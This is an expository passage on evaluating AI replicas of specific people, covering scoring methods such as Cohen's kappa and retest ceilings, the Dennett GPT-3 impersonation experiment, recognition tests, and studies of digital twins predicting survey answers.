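Some evidence suggests that people have stable ways of judging that a replica could capture. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people took a reasoning test twice, and their second answers tended to be closer to their own first answers than to other people's. The tendency was clear, but it explained only a small part of the variation. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* reports a similar result among hospital pharmacists rating the value of their profession's interventions. They agreed poorly with one another, but the 61 who rated the same interventions again after 14 days were fairly consistent with themselves.

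The base model also answers every case, given no material about the target and only an instruction to respond as an experienced geriatrician. Comparing its answers with the replica's shows what the corpus has added. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the person, Peng and colleagues' twins scored 0.748, random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model with no personal information scored 0.734. The model therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers without that information. The twins' answers were also closer to the bare model's than to those of the people they represented. A tester can check whether the same is true of Hallam's replica by counting how often it agrees with the base model when she does not.

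### Fixing the scoring in advance

Before running the replica, the tester writes down how to score it and files a dated copy that nobody can alter. Bafna and colleagues registered their model, prompt, predictions, statistical tests and thresholds for success. Four of their six main predictions passed and two failed, and they could not change the thresholds afterward to make the failed predictions pass.

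The plan should state how many times the replica will answer each case, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) ran each simulated person ten times. On a question about vaccine safety, consistency across runs was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 1 is perfect. A consistent model can still give the same wrong answer every time. Taking the most common of nine answers would be a reasonable rule if the tester chooses it beforehand.

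Details such as how a test handles missing answers can change its result a lot. Park and colleagues found that a script in their first analysis had replaced a simulation's unreadable answers with the participant's own and had scored many answers against the wrong question's options. When they fixed both errors, the correlation between their GPT-4o interview simulations and the participants fell from .74 to .61.

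### Scoring verdicts and reasons

The scorer compares verdicts without seeing the prose around them. If Hallam and the replica have each ticked an option, a computer can compare them. If they answered in free text, someone who doesn't know who wrote which answer first reduces each one to a verdict, such as "change the drug". Otherwise, a scorer who recognises Hallam's phrase "First things first" may give the replica credit for sounding like her.

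Reasons need a separate score, which the tester gets from the pairs of cases that differ by one fact. The tester checks whether adding that fact, such as the stomach ulcer, has the same effect on Hallam's verdict and the replica's. Each fact needs several pairs. If Hallam repeats her answer to an identical case only 85% of the time, her verdicts will differ by chance in about 15% of pairs even when the added fact doesn't affect her judgment.

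Scorers can also compare the explanations by restating each one as a list of considerations in neutral words and marking which considerations appear on both lists. Language models can do this cheaply, but they are erratic scorers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. On one set of difficult items, GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated the task (consistency of about 0.90), but it changed its verdict on 38% of the items when the two answers were swapped. A tester who uses such a model should run each comparison in both orders and check a sample by hand.

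Wording may also affect the scores. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert in judging whether extracted passages explained the outcome of human rights cases. It supplied the expert's sample explanations as brief original comments and in a polished version to test whether wording mattered. Agreement with the expert was mostly only fair, and with 30 documents, the estimates were too uncertain to rely on.

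### Letting the replica abstain

A professional sometimes has no settled view, so a replica should be able to say that it cannot tell what the professional would decide. Language models seldom do this unprompted. In Bafna and colleagues' study, simulated Baltimore residents knew far more about their city than real residents did. The model predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%.

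The tester can ask the replica for a confidence figure with each answer and treat low figures as abstentions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) suggests that this can work after fine-tuning. In all 24 combinations of model and academic field tested, the fine-tuned model was more confident on average when it was right than when it was wrong. In psychology, one model made no mistakes on the 30% of cases where it was most confident. However, these models learned from the decisions of institutions, and one person's corpus may contain too little evidence to calibrate a replica this well.

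Abstaining can also inflate a replica's match rate. Suppose that Hallam's replica declines 30 of 100 cases and matches her on 56 of the other 70. Its match rate is 80%, but the 70 cases it answered are probably the easy ones, and a peer might do just as well on them. The tester should report how many cases the replica answered and compare the replica with the peers on those same cases.

### Cohen's kappa

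Two people who both say yes most of the time will agree often, even if they pay no attention to the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them chooses each option. With two options,

pₑ = tr + (1 − t)(1 − r)

where t is the share of cases in which the target chooses the first option and r is the same share for the replica. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is negative for agreement worse than chance.

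Suppose the replica matches Hallam on 70 cases out of 100. If each of them recommends the drug in half the cases, pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. If each recommends it in 80 cases, pₑ rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.06. A program that always recommended the drug would then match Hallam 80 times, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly all the cases have the same answer. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), two automated judges agreed on 95% of one set of items, but kappa was only 0.54 because most of the items were negatives. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports labels on which three annotators were unanimous 84% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. When one option is rare, kappa depends on a handful of cases, so testers should report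 the raw agreement and the counts as well as kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, also recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at where the disagreements fall.

### A worked example

Hallam, one peer and the replica answer 100 two-option cases, and Hallam answers them all again a month later. The replica matches her first answers on 70 cases, the peer matches them on 65, and Hallam repeats them on 85.

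A builder could divide 70 by 85 and report that the replica is 82% as accurate as Hallam herself. The same calculation would give the peer 76% and a coin flip 59%. The 85% figure often quoted for interview-based agents is a ratio of this kind. Park and colleagues had planned to report such ratios, but the current version of their paper instead puts raw accuracy and the retest rate side by side in the main text.

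The detailed counts are less flattering:

| | Peer agrees with Hallam | Peer disagrees with Hallam | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replica agrees with Hallam | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Replica disagrees with Hallam | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The replica matches Hallam's judgment in 58 of the 65 cases where Hallam and the peer agree, but in only 12 of the 35 where they differ. Each case has only two options, so the replica matches the peer in the other 23. Overall, it agrees with the peer on 81 cases and with Hallam on 70. It is a better copy of the peer than of Hallam, probably because it tends to give the standard answer.

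The replica still leads the peer by five cases, but the lead could easily be luck. The 58 cases that both got right and the 23 that both got wrong give no evidence about which is better. Of the other 19, the replica got 12 right and the peer 7. If the two were equally good, each of the 19 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time (exact two-sided p = 0.36). This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two sets of answers to the same questions.

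### Why the retest rate is not a ceiling

Dividing by 85 assumes that no replica could agree with Hallam more often than she agrees with herself. Many researchers have made a similar assumption about agreement between people. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on how well a program can do. But a person's slips on either occasion can lower her agreement with herself, while a replica that makes no slips is affected only by hers on one occasion, so it could agree with her more often than she does.

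Suppose Hallam has a usual answer to each case and gives it with probability p. She agrees with herself if she gives the usual answer both times or the other answer both times, so her retest rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

A replica that always gives her usual answer agrees with her whenever she gives it, which happens with probability p. The difference between the two rates is

p − A = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

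This is positive whenever p lies between one half and 1, so the perfect replica beats the retest rate. Solving the first equation for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 0.85, p is about 0.92, so the best possible replica would match about 92 of Hallam's 100 answers. The peer matched 65, about 27 fewer than that maximum. Hallam's replica matched 70, 5 more than the peer.

The calculation assumes two options, equal consistency on every case and independent answers. With more than two options, two wrong answers can differ, so the same p gives a lower retest rate.

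Equal consistency is the least realistic assumption. At the other extreme, Hallam might be certain about 70 cases and answer the remaining 30 at random. She would still repeat 85 answers, 70 from certainty and 15 by luck, but a replica could match at most 85 on average. The retest rate equals the ceiling only in this extreme case. The ceiling lies between 85 and 92, depending on how her inconsistency is spread across the cases, so the replica has gained 5 of between 20 and 27 attainable points. Asking the same questions many times would narrow the range. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this with kidney allocation, repeating some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

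The answers are not independent if Hallam remembers her first ones. Memory raises the retest rate and makes her seem more predictable than she is, so the true ceiling would be lower than the one the formula gives.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated the effect by simulation. Two simulated annotators applied the same rule with a lot of random error, which makes them equivalent to one person answering twice. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while a model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35. In further simulations, the model's agreement with the annotators could fall below their agreement with each other when they used a fact it lacked. A replica with no information about the pill box is in the same position.

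The level of agreement between colleagues doesn't limit how closely a replica can match one of them. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) notes that experts may label the same recording of brain activity differently, but that a model can learn to reproduce one expert's judgment.

In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava (2021) treat it as a warning sign when a model predicts people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. They asked 58 people to choose between risky and safe prospects and repeated the problems at least a week later. People agreed with their earlier choices at a kappa of only 0.25, while a standard model had reached 0.43 and 0.51 on older data sets. Sifar and Srivastava argue that a model so much more consistent than people explains their behaviour poorly. But the model reached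 only 0.23 on their own participants, so much of its apparent advantage may have come from overfitting to the older data. Their objection matters if a replica is meant to reproduce the day-to-day variation in Hallam's judgment, but if it is meant to say what she would usually say, it succeeds when it predicts her answers better than her own earlier answers do.

### How many cases are enough?

A hundred cases give only a rough estimate. For a score of 70, the 95% confidence interval for the true match rate runs from about 60% to 78%. The retest rate is uncertain too. If Hallam repeats 85 answers out of 100, her true rate could be between 77% and 91%, which puts the formula's ceiling between 87% and 95%.

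Showing that a replica beats a peer takes more cases. If the true win rates are 12% for the replica and 7% for the peer, as in the example, the tester needs about 600 cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If the lead were ten points and the two still differed on 19% of cases, about 150 cases would be enough. *LLMs learn scientific taste* reports a real comparison on 300 pairs of research pitches, in which a model's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 84.3% after fine-tuning (p = 0.0006).

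At five minutes a case, 600 cases would take Hallam 50 hours, not counting any retest. A tester can save time by trying the cases on peers first and keeping only those on which they disagree, since most of the 100 cases in the example did not distinguish the replica from the peer. The peers who help choose the cases should not also supply the baseline, because the selection would favour cases on which they happened to disagree. Results from cases selected this way would apply only to contested cases. Ten variations on one patient provide less evidence than ten different patients, because the same misunderstanding could determine all ten answers.

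A smaller test can still refute a strong claim. Suppose a company says that its replica agrees with Hallam 85% of the time, but the replica matches her on only 70 of 100 new cases drawn from the same kind of work. The claim is almost certainly false, because a replica that did agree with her 85% of the time would match her on 70 or fewer cases in only about 1 in 10,000 such tests.

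## Can people who know the target tell the replica apart?

In a recognition test, people see several answers to the same question, one by the target and the rest by a replica or other imitator, and try to pick out the target's. This takes much less of the target's time than a large prediction test, which might take Ruth Hallam 50 hours. It also relies on people who know the target well and might notice when a replica gets her wrong.

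### The Dennett experiment

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested a replica of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and the minds of machines. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens in total, making four passes through the text. Dennett gave permission. According to Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, he also had the final say over who could use the model and which of its answers the team published.

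Dennett first wrote a short answer to each of ten philosophical questions. The team then put the same questions to the model, formatted as an interview with Dennett's reply due next. Schwitzgebel's *Results* (2022), a blog post, explains how they selected the model's answers. They cut each answer at the first full stop where it was roughly as long as Dennett's. They discarded any answer that was more than five words shorter than his or that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett". They continued until they had four answers for each question. These rules excluded about a third of the output, and nobody selected among the rest for quality. The team also standardised the quotation marks and dashes so that punctuation would not reveal which answer was Dennett's.

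Judges saw the five answers in random order and guessed which was Dennett's. Someone guessing blindly would be right 20% of the time.

| Judges | Number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 (51%) |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 (48%) |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 (24%) |

The team had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. None got all ten, and only one got nine. The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, but many of them knew the subject: 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett.

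A score of 51% is better than it looks because the experts had to pick one answer out of five. An expert who recognised Dennett's answer for certain on 39% of the questions and guessed on the others would score 51%. With only one machine answer to reject, the same expert would score about 69%. The experts also rated every answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say"). Dennett's own answers averaged 3.5 and the model's 2.3.

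The model did not simply copy his books. Strasser reports that a plagiarism checker flagged no passage in its answers as taken from his work, and found only 5% similarity between the answers and a collection of texts that included the corpus.

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*). A few were nonsense or missed his views entirely, and a few of the best contained points he would "sign on to without further ado". His approval is fairly weak evidence because he had already seen the answers. He also called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some uses of such systems.

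The experts saw only single answers, so Schwitzgebel stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a human. He had no doubt that a long conversation would have exposed the model. He also admitted to cutting three of the 40 machine answers at the wrong length, but leaving out the three questions affected would not have changed the overall result much.

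### Where the machine beat Dennett

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. One of these questions was about free will. Dennett replied that anyone able to ask for reasons and weigh them has free will, and joked that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost it. Eleven of the 25 experts chose a blander answer from the model, which began by distinguishing types of freedom. That answer fitted Dennett's position. He was a prominent compatibilist, meaning he thought free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do, and compatibilists commonly draw such distinctions.

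The other question was whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five experts picked his answer. The most popular choice, picked by eleven, was a machine answer with the opposite view, that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires. It cited the robot builder Rodney Brooks.

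The experts had good reason for their choice. *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) points out that in the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for holding that a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By that standard, even a chess computer has beliefs. Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots in those years. He later became much more sceptical about AI, and warned against "counterfeit people" in a 2023 essay quoted in Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). But his later work made up only a small part of the corpus, and Schwitzgebel suggests that the model's answer was arguably truer to the corpus than Dennett's own.

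It is less clear that Dennett had changed his mind about chess computers. He told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still regarded them as very limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs about where the pieces are. His answer may have expressed a new view or jokingly overstated an old one. Asking him again a few weeks later might have settled the question, but he died in April 2024 (Rao, 2024, *We Are All Dennettians Now*).

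On either reading, the experts would have picked a replica that repeated Dennett's best-known view over one that gave his actual answer. They were comparing the answers with their idea of Dennett, which came largely from the same books the replica was built from.

The questions also covered subjects Dennett had written about: consciousness, God, free will, animal pain and the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could restate his positions convincingly, not whether it could predict his judgment of a case his writing didn't cover.

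### The Personal Imitation Game

In 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues described the Personal Imitation Game, a test in which judges talk with the replica. Three players share a text chat. The target writes naturally, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator, who knows the target, has up to ten minutes to work out which is which. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions that would reveal the target's identity, such as what the interrogator gave the target for a birthday.

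Ten groups of three people who knew each other well first played the game without any AI. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), a result that could easily occur by chance (p = 0.58). Those who guessed wrong still put their chance of being right at 72% on average, compared with 86% for those who guessed right. Closeness may have helped both sides. Nobody in the closest group identified the target, but everybody in the two next closest groups did.

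The replica imitated the paper's lead author and ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Before each reply, the system retrieved 50 passages from an archive of 434,085 messages, of which the author had sent 39%. It added these passages to instructions that included his scores on a 120-item personality test, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography.

Twenty of the author's friends then played in pairs. They had known him for 2 to 13 years, and nobody told them that an AI was taking part. In the first round, the replica and one friend each posed as the author, and the other friend had to pick the real author. The replica won 7 of these 10 games. In the last round, each friend chatted with the author and the replica together, and 13 of the 20 picked the author.

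Neither result differs reliably from chance (p = 0.34 for the first and 0.26 for the second). Significance at the usual 5% level would have required the replica to win 9 of the 10 games against friends, or the friends to identify the author in 15 of the 20 games.

The friends may still have been able to tell the two apart. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate in the last round runs from 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or they may have been quite good at it. If the true rate were 65%, a study would need roughly 90 games for an 80% chance of detecting it. The last round was also uneven, because the author had to keep up two chats at once while a separate copy of the replica handled each one. But the friends had all seen the replica's messages in the first round, which may have helped them spot it.

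### What the judges noticed

Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players after each game. In the games without AI, most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs that someone was diligent or outgoing. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. Of the seven friends who mistook the replica for the author in the last round, five said they had judged by writing style. Others caught the replica because it overdid the style, using too many emojis and writing "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end.

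Readers who took the Dennett quiz used similar clues. One noticed that the real Dennett called people he knew by their first names, while the model used surnames. Dennett's joke about institutionalising people convinced one reader that a machine had written the answer, but another reader recognised him by that kind of remark.

Such clues depend on how the judge knows the target. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with a replica of that person. They took the best replica for the real person in 44% of their chats with it, and recognised the real person 71% of the time. People who often texted the target and people with more experience of AI were better at detecting replicas, but close friends and siblings who seldom texted the target struggled. A colleague who has worked on a ward with Hallam for years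 but never texts her might do badly at this test, though she would be an excellent judge of how Hallam treats patients.

The most reliable way to identify the replicas was to ask about current events or where the person was at that moment. Hallam's replica might fail such a question and still agree with her about every patient, so failing a recognition test doesn't prove that a replica is unfaithful.

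### Does passing show that a replica judges as the target would?

GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now well out of date, and newer replicas are probably harder to detect. But even a replica that friends and experts could never tell from its target might reach different verdicts than the target would.

Style can decide the result of this kind of test. A replica of Hallam that opens with her usual "First things first" but recommends aspirin when she wouldn't might pass for her more easily than one that reaches her verdict in somebody else's words. To prevent this, testers can rewrite all the answers in the same neutral prose, as they would when scoring a prediction test. Judges then have to go by what each answer recommends, so they need to know what Hallam would recommend.

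People who know the target may not know what the target would say about a case outside the replica's corpus. Hallam's colleagues have read her articles and perhaps worked beside her, but if she has never discussed whether dying patients should stop taking blood thinners, they have to extrapolate just as the replica does. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the author's friends had presumably never seen him rescue an elephant. They could tell whether a plan sounded like him, but the researchers had no independent record of the plan he would have chosen, so nobody could check whether the replica's plan matched it.

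Judges who don't know the real answer may fall back on a stereotype of the target. For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions as panellists on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. The 948 British participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. Yet when they compared the two, they judged the content different in about half of the cases and similar in only about a third. Imitations that resembled the real answer in content were no more likely to seem authentic (the correlation was −0.16). The published version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), reports that differences in style didn't affect the ratings either.

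Participants rated real answers as less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attributed them to the wrong panellist. They evidently had some idea of what each panellist would say, but it was too rough for them to tell a real answer from an invented one that suited the speaker.

Professional colleagues could make the same mistake for a different reason, by assuming that the target thinks as they do. In the worked example of 100 cases, Hallam and her replica gave the same verdict on 70. Suppose the peer now acts as judge, sees only the two verdicts on each case, and picks as Hallam's the one he would give himself. On those 70 cases he can only guess, and he will be right about 35 times. On the other 30, he agrees with Hallam 7 times and with the replica 23 times. He therefore identifies Hallam correctly in about 42 of the 100 cases and mistakes the replica for her in about 58, so the replica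 passes the test easily.

The best argument for recognition tests is that people who know the target well notice wrong opinions. Experts on Dennett did far better than the online participants, and they rejected his own answer about robots because they were paying attention to its content. One of the author's friends became suspicious after calling another player incompetent and getting no reaction, because the real author "would've pushed back". When Guo and colleagues tested replicas built from a volunteer's private messages, acquaintances picked the volunteer's own answers most often, but strangers did not.

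The reply is right about views that the judges already know. If several experts independently point out that an answer contradicts a position the target still holds, the builder has found a real fault without taking up the target's time. A recognition test can therefore be a useful screen, especially if judges have to explain their choices, so that testers can separate complaints about the replica's opinions from complaints about style, such as its use of emojis. But the same knowledge led the experts on Dennett to reject his real answer, and it helps least on new cases, which are what people would want a replica for.

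Testers can measure how much the judges know by asking them to predict the target's verdict on each case before they see any answers. If Hallam's colleagues predict her verdicts correctly 90% of the time, they would probably notice a wrong verdict from the replica, so a pass would be some evidence that the replica is faithful. If they are right only 65% of the time, they would miss many of its mistakes. But testers need Hallam's own verdicts to calculate that percentage, and they could compare those verdicts with the replica's directly.

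## How well do models predict the answers of specific people?

Language models predict a stranger's survey answers far better than chance, but largely from how people in general answer. How well they predict the ways a particular person differs from others depends on the question. Given a long interview with each person, they distinguish people's social attitudes fairly well, but they are still poor at predicting who will be generous in a game played for real money. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public, because researchers can recruit them by the thousand.

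### Two-hour interviews

The best-known result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). This is the original version of the interview study, and a later analysis corrected two scoring errors. An AI interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 Americans for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's input and told the model to imitate that person.

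The simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Their answers matched the participants' 68.85% of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated their first answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted 85%.

The questions had 3.7 options on average, so random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. A simulation that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology was right roughly 58% of the time, or 71% after the same division. Those four facts therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that the interview gave. A simulation given a short paragraph in which participants described themselves did no better, at 70% after the division.

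The content of the interviews seems to have mattered more than the speakers' wording. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-pointed summaries, which kept the facts but removed the original wording, the score fell only from 85% to 83%. It was still 79% after they deleted four-fifths of each transcript at random.

### Twins built from 500 answers

Peng and colleagues set a harder test in 2025, starting from Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Its creators had reported that digital twins built from these answers were about 72% accurate on withheld questions, or 88% after dividing by the participants' own consistency.

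Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new pre-registered studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, received all of that person's earlier answers and then took the same studies.

The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins that had only demographic facts and 0.08 for the bare model. The full twins were only slightly more accurate than the bare model, and demographic facts alone produced almost all of that gain (0.746 accuracy, against 0.748 for the full twins). Peng and colleagues also tried other models (including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), a lower temperature, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier answers. The highest correlation was 0.23.

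The language model was probably not the only problem. Peng and colleagues gave the same 500 answers to a conventional statistical model, which could also learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with data from 650 other people, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. Answers to long questionnaires about personality and money may contain little information about whether someone will share a particular news story.

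### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues also identified five systematic ways in which the twins misrepresented people. The first was insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. For example, if one person would answer 1 on a seven-point scale and another 7, their twins might answer 3 and 5.

Stereotyping means that the twins relied on demographic facts even when they had much more information. Their answers were about twice as far from the real people's answers as from the answers of twins given only demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin answering as an average woman instead of as one individual woman.

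The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues call this difference in accuracy representation bias.

The fourth distortion was ideological. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of their human counterparts. They also described online advertising as less intrusive and other people as fairer and more trustworthy.

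The twins were also hyper-rational. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a right answer, and they did not make some common errors of judgment, such as the attraction effect, in which people like an option more after a similar but clearly worse one is added.

### Why 85% and 0.20 can both be true

The two numbers measure different things. Suppose Ann and Ben, two invented people, answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model gives both of them the same predictions:

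| Question | Ann | Ben | Prediction for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The predictions are off by two-thirds of a point on average, an accuracy of 0.89 on Peng and colleagues' scale. Across the three questions, they correlate perfectly with Ann's answers and with Ben's. But they contain no information about how Ann and Ben differ, so the correlation across people on each question counts as zero.

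Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people. The 85% is a rate of matching answers, and the correlations in the original interview study were calculated across questions for each person. The method of comparison makes a large difference even within one study. In the current version of their paper, Park and colleagues had participants and simulations play five economic games, such as deciding how much money to give a stranger. The interview simulations' choices correlated at .48 with each participant's choices across the five games. When the researchers instead compared who gave more within each game, the average correlation was only .11.

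The questions and the personal data differed too. The General Social Survey covers topics such as religion, work and class, which people also mention when they tell their life stories. By the researchers' count, participants stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about new scenarios that had little to do with the personality tests and economic choices in the twins' input.

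The baselines also differ. The simulations' 85% is relative to people's own consistency, whereas Peng and colleagues compared their twins with a model that had no personal data but whose training already captures a good deal about how people answer.

### Separating the person from the average

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of such scores is about the person at all. They divided each answer into parts:

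answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view of this question + noise

Ruth Hallam, the invented geriatrician, might have a general tendency to be more cautious than her colleagues. She might also have particular views, such as being bolder than they are about patients who fall and stricter about patients who miss their tablets. A replica that had learned only that she was cautious would get her view on patients who fall wrong.

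When Ahn and colleagues rescored the original Twin-2K-500 twins, the twins were 72.7% accurate. Predicting the average answer for everyone was 75.6% accurate. Dividing by people's own consistency raises these scores to 89% and 93%. The comparison slightly favors the average, because it was calculated from other people's answers to the same questions, which the twins didn't have. It still shows that a score close to 90% doesn't require any information about the person.

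Inconsistent answers from participants were not the main reason the twins failed to predict individual differences. Participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences from noise. About 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable, with 6 percentage points coming from general tendencies and 55 from particular views. The twins recovered about a third of the stable variation from general tendencies and a tenth of that from particular views. A person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the twins never saw, recovered 58% of the stable variation from particular views.

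The twins recovered about a quarter of people's particular views on ten questions about government policies, but less than 1% on the other 29. People's views were about equally stable in both sets. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the personal data lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them.

In both cases examined, fine-tuning made the model worse at recovering people's particular views. In one case, the fine-tuned model's answers became almost as varied as real people's, so the twins looked more individual even though they matched the real people less well. However, these models were trained on many people's survey answers at once, and a model trained on one author's books might behave differently.

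*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in experiments. Twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little information about which people departed from it. Newer models and richer personal data improved some results, but not reliably enough to let researchers survey fewer people.

### Richer data and a newer model

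Park and colleagues respond to much of this criticism in the current version of the interview study. They reran their simulations on Claude Opus 5.5 and added a condition that combined each interview with the person's answers to other survey questions. They confirmed Peng and colleagues' finding for simulations given only demographic facts, which matched the bare model's answers 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. But simulations given both the interview and the survey answers matched the bare model's answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The people matched their own answers 80% of the time.

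These simulations also captured differences between people. Across people, their answers correlated with the participants' at 0.64 on questions with ordered options and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. When participants answered the same questions again, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.76 and 0.88. All four figures estimate the correlation between underlying opinions, which is usually higher than an ordinary correlation, so they are not directly comparable with 0.20. The task was also easier, because the simulations were given the same person's answers to the rest of the survey. Still, the result is good evidence that a current model can capture a particular person's attitudes when it has plenty of closely related material.

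In the games, however, no simulation came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice for everyone, and the richer data did not reduce the simulations' hyper-rationality. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the paper's authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They founded it after the study's design and data collection but before the paper's revisions. Outside researchers can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulations' responses, but not the interviews, which are hard to anonymise.

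### What twins recover and what they miss

Psychologists can also compare twins with people by checking whether a test measures the same thing in both. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran Twin-2K-500 twins on six language models. Accuracy was 68% to 72%, close to the original result. But the correlations across people were mostly below .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers.

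The twins also missed many human biases. Of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma looked for, the models reproduced between 5 and 11. One task tests whether an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates of the number of African countries towards it. Three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, at least about 93% of the time. In another task, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. With five of the models, fewer than 10% of the twins refused.

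Twins did better at reproducing the broad structure of personality. Psychologists often describe personality by five traits, and people's answers to questions about the same trait tend to be correlated. One model's twins gave answers that formed the same five groups whatever personal information they had, though the other models were less consistent. But none of the twins passed a stricter test called metric invariance, which requires each question to be as strongly related to its trait in twins as in people. Without it, a one-point difference in a trait score may not mean the same thing for twins as for the people they represent.

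Models given only information closely related to personality predicted answers nearly as well as models given everything known about the person. Those given only demographic facts did worse. Zhang and Ma added dates and descriptions of current events to the models' instructions for surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the date, but their accuracy hardly changed. Telling a model to answer as Hallam would have in 2019 might therefore do little to recover the views she held then.

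### TwinVoice

Surveys have fixed options, but most replicas have to write their own replies. *TwinVoice* tests models on 2,000 replies from Chinese microblogs, 2,500 Telegram messages in several languages, and 1,187 speeches by characters in eight novels. A model reads the person's history and a new post, message or scene, then either picks the real reply from four options or writes its own, which GPT-5 judges.

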